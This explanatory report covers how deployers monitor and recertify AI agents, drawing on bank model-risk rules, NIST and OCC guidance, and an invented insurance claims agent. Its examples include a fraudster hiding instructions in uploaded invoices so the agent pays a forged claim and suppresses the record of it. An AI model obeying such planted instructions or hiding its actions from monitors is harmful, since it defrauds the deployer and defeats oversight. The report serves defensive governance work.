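# Continuous monitoring and recertification of AI agents: why it is rare outside banking and what it requires

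## What it means to monitor and recertify an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that explains an insurance policy, an agent might read a claim, look up the policy, work out what the insurer owes and send the money. Organisations commonly test and then approve an agent before putting it to work. That approval is based on the agent as tested, but the agent can change afterwards if its owner gives it a new tool or the supplier of the underlying model replaces that model with a newer one. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system, continuously or at intervals, after it has gone into use. Recertification is a renewed, documented decision, based on fresh evidence, that the agent may keep running.

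The provider supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. These are often different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that almost all run on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Where a business builds its own agent on a software company's platform, the Index describes the result as a joint product, and neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed. The platform company cannot foresee every use. The business, as deployer, cannot inspect the model, so it may have to answer for an agent that it approved without being able to see all of it.

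### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into components. The model does the planning, and instructions in ordinary language, usually in a standing text called the system prompt, set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by writing to a database or making a payment. Protocols are the standard formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and each other. The deployer adds controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and a log of what the agent does.

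IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. A deployer can widen either without changing the model. An agent that could only read a customer database poses a different risk once it can write to it, and so does an agent whose payments no longer need a person's approval.

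An agent's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and data sources. The running example is an invented insurer whose claims agent settles 1,000 small household claims a day and pays up to $1,000 on each. The agent uses a model hosted on an outside provider's computers. At the time of approval, it decided 1% of claims wrongly, by paying claims it should have refused, refusing claims it should have paid, or getting the amount wrong. That comes to ten wrong decisions a day, with at most $10,000 at stake.

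| Part of the configuration | At approval | A change that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version of the provider's hosted model | The provider retires that version and offers a successor |
| Instructions | The claims rules, and when to pass a claim to a member of staff | A manager adds a line asking for shorter explanations |
| Tools | Policy lookup, invoice and photo reader, weather records, payments | The insurer connects a fraud-scoring service |
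| Permissions | Pay or refuse claims of up to $1,000 | The insurer raises the limit |
| Memory | Notes on each customer's earlier claims, which the agent reads and adds to | Mistaken notes pile up and affect later claims |
| Data sources | Policy wordings and a price list for household goods | The price list goes out of date |

Real insurers already do something close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that seven cooperating agents have handled food-spoilage claims of under A$500 in Australia since July 2025, though a person still makes every payout decision. The company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The invented agent combines the two arrangements, since it is an AI agent and pays claims without human approval.

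### How an approved agent changes

Deployers have less say over the model than over the other parts of an agent. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers move to each new default version automatically, or keep the current version until Microsoft retires it and move then. Customers can also decline upgrades altogether, but their deployment stops working when the model is retired. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, so an insurer on the automatic setting would have about that long to repeat its tests. Microsoft advises against using preview models in production, and customers using them cannot stay on a retiring version. Under these terms, a deployer can postpone a change of model but cannot keep the same hosted model indefinitely.

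An agent can also get worse when its model hasn't changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) puts the start at 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the interface seem frozen. A separate fault affected how much earlier context the product retained. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt asking for less wordy answers. Combined with other prompt changes, it hurt code quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, had not changed. Each alteration reached different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to tell from the usual ones, and Anthropic's own tests did not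 at first reproduce the problems.

A silent update is a change that a provider makes without telling the deployer, who learns of it, if at all, from the agent's behaviour. Other changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. The claims agent's memory grows with every case, prices rise, and a wet winter brings in a different mix of claims from the one in the test. Gradual change of this kind in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results is usually called drift. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials, adds that the external services an agent depends on can also alter its behaviour.

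### Testing, monitoring, audit and certification

Validation tests whether a system is fit for its stated use, and is ideally done by people who did not build it. Most validation happens before release. IMDA recommends checking whether an agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's procedures, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors and unusual cases. It also advises running the same test several times, because an agent can take different steps from the same starting point.

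*VITAL* points out that there are too many combinations of inputs, tool states and sequences of steps for such tests to cover them all. An early mistake can also pass through later steps that each work correctly. The claims agent might misread the date on an invoice, correctly look up the weather for the wrong day, and then refuse a valid storm claim by applying the rules correctly.

It is also difficult to ensure that an agent remains valid over time, and researchers have given this little attention. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time. One reviewer screened the papers, and the count measures how much researchers have published, not how good the methods are. Still, the imbalance fits the assumption, which Mirto and colleagues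 find in simplified forms of software testing, that correctness is established before release.

Monitoring is meant for cases where that assumption fails. It starts with the trace, the time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls and actions on one task. A trace shows that the claims agent refused a claim and which steps led to the refusal, but not whether the refusal was right. To find out, the insurer needs an outcome label, a later and trusted judgment of the result, perhaps from an experienced claims handler who re-examines the file.

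An audit is a more formal examination, usually at set intervals, of whether an agent and the people responsible for it have met the requirements. It may draw on monitoring records, and the line between the two is not firm. Certification is a formal statement that a system met certain requirements when it was assessed. A certificate for the claims agent could record the 1% error rate and the configuration that produced it. Recertification is a decision about whether that statement still holds and whether the agent should keep working. The name varies by field. *VITAL* calls it revalidation, while *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of how the Pentagon buys software, uses the term re-authorization for what follows material model changes. The study draws on M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum that supports contracts requiring new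 versions to meet performance standards before they go into use.

Oversight can be scheduled, triggered by events, or continuous. Suppose the claims agent's error rate doubles to 2% the day after a review. It would make about 3,650 additional wrong decisions before the next review if reviews were yearly, and about 300 if they were monthly. A daily check could in principle limit the number to a few dozen, if it detected the change. Monitoring alone does not renew the agent's approval, because somebody still has to look at the results and decide.

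Events can also prompt that decision. IMDA suggests that deployers define triggers for review, such as model updates, altered tools, a new business context, falling performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review depends on the risk. A change is material if its possible effect on behaviour or harm is large enough to require recertification. IMDA gives model updates and adjustments to autonomy as examples of material changes, which may need a full review, and prompt refinements as examples of minor ones, which may need less. But in the Claude Code case, one added instruction, together with other prompt edits, was enough to damage the agent's work. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, so deployers take a risk when they release prompt changes without testing them.

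### What there is to monitor

The fullest attempt so far to define the terms is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any measurement in that period, including tracking, evaluation and data collection, whether or not it is continuous. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not the spread of AI through the economy.

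Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by giving the abstracts to three language models and comparing the results with their own draft. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 attendees. They put the total at over 250, though these figures add up to 216. Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and used them to revise the categories.

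The outcome is six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply them to the claims agent.

| Category | What it asks | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job? | The share of sampled decisions that a claims handler judges wrong, compared with 1% at approval |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | The time from filing to decision, and the number of failed payment calls |
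| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | How many customers who receive a refusal can say why they received it |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Uploaded invoices that contain hidden instructions to approve the claim |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws and rules? | The share of refusal letters that include the notice of appeal rights required by law |
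| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Whether similar claims fail more often in poorer districts |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a hidden instruction that gets a false claim paid is both a security failure and a wrong decision. But the distinctions help a deployer notice what it isn't monitoring. An insurer that watched only response times and failed payments could conclude that the service was working normally while the agent refused valid claims all day.

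The document is a careful record of what practitioners and researchers find difficult about monitoring. It does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well any method works. The workshop quotations come from notes, since nobody recorded the sessions. Participants talked comparatively often about human factors, while the papers gave more space to security, and neither covered operations or compliance much. The obstacles they named include weak incentives, high costs, drift, scattered logs and missing outcome labels. Basic questions also remain open, including how often to monitor (one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") and how monitoring differs from an audit.

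### Five views and three disagreements

Banks use model risk management to list, validate, monitor and govern their quantitative models. Applied to an agent, this means adding it to the list and having people independent of its builders validate it and keep checking it. US bank regulators instead judge agents by their consequences, outside the model rules. Under the product-safety view, an agent is approved as a product, changes to it are agreed in advance, and it must be monitored in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act makes monitoring after deployment a condition of compliance for high-risk systems. Supporters of certification want certificates that expire on a fixed date or lapse when the agent changes. The runtime view relies on automated checks that can restrict an agent while it is working.

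These views stem from a disagreement about whether an approved agent stays the same long enough for the approval to mean much. People also disagree about whether monitoring can detect a harmful change in time to prevent most of the damage. It is unclear why continuous oversight is rare outside banking. Other organisations may lack the means, lack a reason to pay for it, or not need it.

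## The banking view: list every model, validate it independently and keep monitoring it

Banks have spent more than 25 years developing model risk management, a method for overseeing models that they rely on but cannot fully trust. Advocates of the banking view want organisations to apply it to AI agents as well. They argue that an agent is another system whose deployer bears the consequences of its errors, and that banks already have a method that works for such systems.

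### From a catalogue of models to SR 11-7

By 2000, American banks were using computer models to score borrowers, value securities and estimate their exposure to interest rates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had seen managers seriously harm their banks' profits and reputations by relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into a model's results. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) set out three ways to check a model: having an independent reviewer examine its logic, comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with what later happens.

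The OCC also wanted banks to keep a catalogue of their models and to send every change for independent review, partly to prevent concealment. A modest change to an assumption about future interest-rate swings can make a bank's exposure look smaller and hide trading losses or a breach of its limits from senior managers. The OCC held that models bought from vendors need checking too, even if they have survived in the market. Banks that validated vendor models often found material errors.

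In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC expanded these ideas into a full system in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They traced model risk to errors in the model itself and to the use of a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. Since testing can't eliminate either, they expected banks to limit, monitor and revise their models as well as validate them.

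Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive to find faults if their bonus depends on launching the model, and lacks influence if the lending department can ignore them.

The OCC (2026) and its fellow agencies withdrew this 2011 guidance in 2026, along with the OCC's 1997 instructions on credit-scoring models. The replacement does not cover AI agents. Advocates of the banking view still start from the 2011 text.

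### One credit-scoring model through a full cycle

Suppose a bank builds a model that scores 10,000 applicants a year for personal loans and forecasts how many will default within 12 months. It sorts them into low, middle and high score bands and refuses everyone in the low band. The developers document the model's purpose, data, theory and known limits, and test it on ordinary and extreme inputs.

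The bank then enters the model in its inventory. Under SR 11-7, the entry covers the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. The agencies didn't prescribe a ranking system, but they wanted more important models to be validated more rigorously. This bank ranks the model high because it uses the model to make most of its consumer lending decisions.

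People with no stake in the result now validate the model. They check whether the data resemble the applicants the bank will see, since a model built on existing customers may misjudge new applicants. They change one input at a time, then several together, to see whether small changes cause large jumps in the score. They also compare the results with a credit bureau's scores, which is called benchmarking. The validators can reject the model or restrict its use. In this case they approve it for personal loans and bar its use for mortgages.

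Ongoing monitoring starts on the first day of use. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also record how often loan officers overrule the model's score. If those overrides regularly turn out better than the model's decisions, the model probably needs revising.

Outcomes analysis compares the forecasts with what borrowers did. The full results take a year, so until then the bank tracks early signs such as missed first payments. At the end of the year it has 5,000 loans in the middle band, where the model forecast a default rate of 2%, or 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, the number should fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, but the bank counts 150. Borrowers do not default independently in a recession, so the true range is wider, but the bank should still investigate a gap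 this large. It also cannot find out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

After the developers revise the model, the bank runs the old and new versions side by side, compares both with actual defaults, and has the revision validated before it goes live. Even without a revision, SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, and described full validation at some fixed interval as good practice.

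Banks usually divide this work into three lines of defence. The lending department owns the model and answers for its use. A separate risk-control group manages the validation and can restrict the model. Internal audit checks whether the other two did their jobs, without repeating their work. The Federal Reserve and OCC described much the same division in 2011 but did not use the phrase "three lines of defence".

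### The population stability index

Default data arrive slowly, so banks also watch for changes in who is applying. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of applicants the bank expected in each score band with the share it got. For each band, the bank takes the actual share minus the expected share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the expected share, and adds up the results:

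PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Suppose the bank expected 20% of applicants in the low band, 60% in the middle and 20% in the high band, but the actual shares are 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
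| High | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.059 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and opposite shifts cannot cancel out. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is considered stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift that may require a new model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC left banks to set their own thresholds.

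At 0.059, this bank would take no action, even though 50% more applicants than it expected fell into the low band. If all the extra low-band applicants came from the middle band, the index would reach 0.1 when the low band held about 33% of all applicants, and 0.25 when it held about 41%. The levels are also the same for every sample size. With ten bands and no real change, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 for 100 applicants and about 0.001 for 10,000.

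The index does not measure whether the model's forecasts are right. The bank in this example had 50% more defaults than forecast in its middle band while the index stayed in the stable range. If a recession doubled the default rate in every band but the same kinds of people kept applying, the index would be zero. The index could also set off an alert when the forecasts are right, for example if an advertising campaign attracted younger applicants and the model scored them all correctly.

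With an agent, monitoring the distribution of decisions can also miss a change in the reasons for them. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change, perhaps in a way that a dishonest applicant could exploit.

### The case for treating agents the same way

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the fullest case for the banking view. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They argue that model risk management starts from two premises: every model is wrong in ways its builders cannot fully see, and the institution using it bears the consequences. Neither premise is specific to finance, and both apply to an insurer that lets an agent pay claims or a hospital that uses one to sort patients.

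The 2011 guidance also covered models that a bank cannot inspect, a problem most deployers of agents now share. The agencies recognised that vendors keep some components secret, but they still expected a bank to validate its own use of the product, rely more on benchmarking and on varying the inputs, and monitor results with its own data. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model. An insurer whose claims agent runs on a hosted model could do all of this without seeing the model's weights.

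An inventory would also help such an insurer. When a provider announces that it is retiring a model version, the insurer could look up which agents run on it and who has to test them. In a bank, risk-control staff have the authority to restrict a model, so a bad monitoring result goes to someone who can act on it.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that validating a system once and reviewing it periodically cannot keep up with agents that learn, interact and behave differently from run to run. This is too harsh on SR 11-7, in which the agencies called for continuing validation and for monitoring at a frequency that suits the risk. It is fairer as a criticism of practice because, according to Kurshan and colleagues, many traditional institutions still depend on manual periodic reviews. They propose adding layers to the existing system, designed to be compatible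 with the model-risk rules: controls beside each model that act within milliseconds, oversight by the firm, agents run by regulators that look for dangerous patterns across the market, and independent auditors. A deeper objection is that an agent may change too quickly for any validation to be of much use.

The definition of a model is a more practical obstacle. The claims agent produces a quantitative estimate when it works out a payment, but not when it refuses a claim or writes to a customer. In 2011 the agencies excluded methods without quantitative output from the guidance but still asked banks to control them rigorously. Anyone applying the practice to agents therefore has to widen the definition first.

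### Adapting each stage to an agent

Nagaraj and Lee propose an equivalent for each stage of the cycle. The right-hand column applies their proposals to the invented insurer's claims agent.

| Stage in a bank | Proposal for agents | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and ranking | A register that ranks agents by autonomy, by how far their actions can be undone, and by how much they can affect | The entry records that the agent pays up to $1,000 without human approval |
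| Development standards | Permissions, review, reversal and shutdown designed before deployment | The agent has no permission to change a customer's bank details |
| Independent validation | Attacks by an independent team, including tests that the agent cannot recognise as tests | Testers submit forged invoices among ordinary ones |
| Ongoing monitoring | Comparison of actual harm with the harm assumed at approval, and revalidation after a change of model version | Staff compare wrongful payments with the level expected at approval |
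| Capital and stress tests | The cheapest set of safeguards that keeps harm within limits under every attack considered | The insurer compares the cost of more reviewers with that of a lower payment limit |
| Risk limits | Separate limits for different harms, and outright bans on some | The finance department sets the limit for wrongful payments, and the privacy office the limit for leaked records |
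| View across all models | An assumption that agents on the same model fail together | A fraud-checking agent on the same model does not count as an independent safeguard |
| Three lines of defence | The deploying team, an independent agent-risk group, and audit | The claims department owns the agent but cannot approve it alone |

By their own assessment, the register and the three lines of defence carry over well, validation and monitoring carry over in part, and capital does not carry over at all. A bank holds capital to absorb financial losses. The insurer can also set money aside for wrongful payments, but money cannot make a customer's leaked medical records private again.

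The calculation behind these proposals adapts a standard banking formula. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect. If each step has a probability *h* of causing a harmful action and the agent takes *T* steps before a person checks, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

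Suppose the claims agent has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each of ten steps. The chance that it goes wrong somewhere in the claim is then about 1%. Severity depends on how often the insurer notices in time and can recover the money. If it notices half of all wrongful payments and recovers 60% of those, it gets back 30% of the money and loses 70%. With $1,000 at stake, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.7 × $1,000, or about $7 a claim. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps to 20 slightly less than doubles the probability, to just under 2%, although they describe the increase as more than proportional.

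Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the three quantities vary independently, but they warn that an attack can raise all of them at once. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice makes a wrongful payment more likely, and may also suppress the record of it and gain access to other accounts. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the figure from multiplying the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

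Their most important result concerns harm that nobody can undo. If an agent causes at least $50,000 of irreversible damage in about 0.59% of its sessions, those sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, and the average loss across that worst 1% is at least about $29,500. The organisation in their example tolerates $2,500. Better detection or reversal cannot bring the loss down to that level, so the only option left is to prevent the damage, for example by withholding the permission that makes the action possible.

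The result depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop the damaging action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it weakens if reviewers can block some of these actions, as they could if a person had to approve each one beforehand. The banking view still has a limit for agents that act first and are reviewed later, because monitoring and revalidation can reduce repeated errors but come too late to prevent a single disastrous one.

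They check their theorems against simulations and take none of the parameters from a real deployment. They describe estimating those parameters as the main unsolved problem. The mathematics can therefore show how an agent's risks relate to one another, but an insurer could not yet use it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

### Suspending an agent when its model changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn the inventory into software that scans the agents' configuration files, records each agent's model version, tools and instructions, and ranks the agents. The software prevents any agent without a current validation from running. Nagaraj is an author of both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of the banking view.

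An agent's ranking score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score, where impact is rated from 1 to 10, autonomy is rated from 1 to 5, and the tool score is capped at 20. Agents scoring 28.5 or more go in the top tier, and those below 15.2 go in the lowest. The claims agent would rate 4 for autonomy, because it passes exceptions to staff but nobody reviews its routine decisions. Its three read-only tools and its payment tool give it a tool score of 7. An impact rating of 5 would put it in the lowest tier with a score of 14.8, and a rating of 6 would put it in the middle tier with 17.2. A one-point difference in judgment therefore changes how closely the insurer monitors the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner choose the impact rating and the chief risk officer countersign it.

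Their strictest rule applies when the provider releases a new model version. The system immediately suspends the agent and discards the baseline it used to monitor the agent's behaviour. The agent can resume only after it passes a new validation, which also builds a new baseline. Agents in the top two tiers cannot get an exemption. SR 11-7, by contrast, let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures.

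This rule would stop an insurer from relying on an approval given to a different model. It would also be expensive, because the claims agent handles 1,000 claims a day and a three-day validation would leave staff with 3,000. The insurer could avoid most of that work by testing the new version during the provider's notice period. But if the new version failed and the provider had already retired the old one, there would be no approved version to run, so the insurer would still need people who can settle claims.

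The system queries the provider for new versions every hour for the top tier, daily for the middle and weekly for the lowest. It can detect a new version only if the provider gives it a new label. These checks would not have caught the changes that harmed Claude Code, since the model's weights stayed the same. A separate rule suspends an agent if its registered instructions change, but a deployer can apply that rule only to instructions it can see.

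To catch other changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. Software converts this reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system uses the average vector from the validated examples as a baseline and measures how far the average of the latest 100 cases differs from it in direction. A moderate difference leads to human review, while one more than 1.5 times the alert threshold suspends the agent and every agent that depends on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept that written reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its answer, and they treat a shift in it as a reason to investigate.

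They tried the system on 17 simulated agents, using artificial vectors and no language model. When they made one important agent fail, the system blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees that outcome, so this result confirms only that the software follows the rule. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning they had shifted and none of the ten others, but the shift was large. Their more useful finding was that a simpler way of setting the threshold would have falsely flagged unchanged agents in the top tier about 90% of the time, because it did not account for chance variation in an average over only 100 cases. They did not simulate a change of model version, so the suspension rule remains untested.

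### Bank supervisors outside the United States

British and Canadian supervisors have their own model rules, which differ in whom they cover. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. The authority, part of the Bank of England, expects banks to identify and rank their models, validate them independently, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. The statement covers models bought from vendors and treats AI as one modelling technique among others. The authority's *PS6/23* (2023) limits the statement to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. In August 2026, the online rulebook's entry for *SS1/23* showed that the authority had updated the statement, so these details may have changed.

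In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks and insurers, opened a consultation on proposed guidelines for managing AI risk broadly, including risk from agents. IMDA's separate framework for agents offers guidance to deployers in any industry.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), fits agents best, though it does not take effect until 1 May 2027. The law firm DWW notes that the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, whereas the new one covers anything that "processes input data to generate results". The new version would therefore cover the claims agent's refusals as well as its payments.

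Several of the guideline's provisions suit agents, although it does not single them out. OSFI lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors that can raise its risk rating. It expects institutions to monitor outside dependencies, including version updates, and to have procedures for autonomous decision-making. Changes to a model's supporting components or significant changes in its data should prompt a review. SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. OSFI lets the interval depend on the risk but requires every model in the inventory to have a date for its next review. The guideline also applies to insurers, so an insurer running the claims agent in Canada would come under it from May 2027. The same company in Britain would fall outside SS1/23 as published in 2023.

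## The US bank regulators' view: judge agents by their consequences, outside the model rules

In April 2026, US bank regulators narrowed their model rules and left out systems like the claims agent, whereas Canada's supervisor widened its rules to cover them. The US regulators still expect banks to control their agents, but they want the strength of the controls to depend on the damage an agent could do, regardless of how advanced its technology is.

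### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies still describe effective challenge, validation, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as sound practice, and want banks to validate models bought from vendors.

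But the agencies narrowed the definition of a model. A method must now be complex as well as quantitative, and it must use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. A credit score that forecasts defaults is still a model. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory, such as a program that rejects every application with a missing signature.

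The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets, but this is not a legal threshold. A smaller bank may need the guidance if it relies on many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. A bank of any size can do less for models it considers immaterial, perhaps only listing them and watching for signs that they have become important.

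The agencies also replaced SR 11-7's yearly review with a looser timetable for validation that depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before finishing validation. Sound practice is then to warn users of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The biggest change for bank examiners is the agencies' statement that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to the law firm Davis Polk, this is a deliberate departure from examiners' long practice of treating the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The agencies add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

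In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI models. For any system it doesn't cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

SR 26-2 can cover only part of a single decision. Suppose a bank connects an agent to an older statistical model that scores claims for fraud. SR 26-2 covers the fraud model but not the agent, even though the agent decides what to do with the score. The agencies regard extending a model to a new use as a reason to consider further analysis, so the bank should check whether the fraud score suits its new purpose. How to test the agent's use of the score is left to the bank's general governance.

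### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential. The term therefore covers an ordinary customer-service chatbot, though some readers will know it as a name for AI far beyond human ability. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

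The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC still expects all of a bank's activities to be safe, sound and lawful, whatever technology the bank uses. A bank would be wise to read the framework anyway, since it indicates what an examiner may ask.

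Its central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision people have handed over) and by the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. That agent would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, so classifying by consequence can identify dangerous systems that the model definition misses.

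The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column applies them to the claims agent.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Written rules on which claims it may settle and which it must pass to staff |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | A customer goes without money owed, or a forged claim succeeds |
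| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system rejects any payment over $1,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | A named manager receives the error rate every week |
| Resilience | Whether the company can contain a failure, recover and keep working | Staff can stop the agent and settle claims by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testers try to push through a payment of $1,001 |

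A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the components in more detail. Nearly all of them are things a bank "may" do. Before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may reassess the agent's risk and document what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when people should review or suspend it. The bank may also revisit privacy questions when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

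A bank that did all this would come close to recertifying its agents, though the framework does not require it to. The approach also depends on the bank learning that something has changed, so an unannounced update would not prompt a reassessment unless monitoring detected its effects.

The OCC suggests that banks set their monitoring measures and alert thresholds according to the agent's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its behaviour normally varies and how quickly it changes. Monitoring may include real-time observation, and may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Average performance may barely change even when a rare event causes a large loss. The claims agent, for example, decides about 365,000 claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If it paid 500 forged claims of $1,000 each in one night, the company would lose $500,000, but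 the error rate for the year would rise only to about 1.1%.

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may likewise depend on how much the use matters. The OCC says some principles of model risk management may still be instructive, but banks may adapt them to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same input, or rely on a provider's continuously updated model. A bank could therefore apply SR 26-2's validation methods to an agent that SR 26-2 does not cover.

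### Where the claims agent would fall

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The OCC does not supervise insurers, so suppose a national bank uses the same agent, with the same volumes and limits, to settle customers' claims over faulty card purchases.

Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank could weigh: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, permissions, and links to other systems. Several of these make the claims agent riskier. It pays out money, nobody approves its routine decisions, it reads personal records, and the bank cannot inspect the hosted model. But no payment exceeds $1,000, the bank can correct a wrongful refusal if the customer complains, and it can recover some wrongful payments. If the bank used three tiers, the agent would probably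 belong in the middle, above an assistant that drafts internal memos and below an agent that could transfer a company's entire balance.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring formula could put the same agent in the lowest tier. That would be hard to defend under the OCC's principle, because the agent makes so many unchecked decisions about customers' money.

The tier can change while the model stays the same. If the bank raised the payment limit from $1,000 to $10,000 and the agent still made ten wrong decisions a day, the most the bank could lose or wrongly withhold would rise from $10,000 a day to $100,000, though the agent's measured accuracy would not change. The agent could also stay in the same tier if a new model version with the same permissions made twice as many mistakes. The tier helps a bank decide how much checking an agent needs, but the bank still has to do the checking to find out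 whether the agent works.

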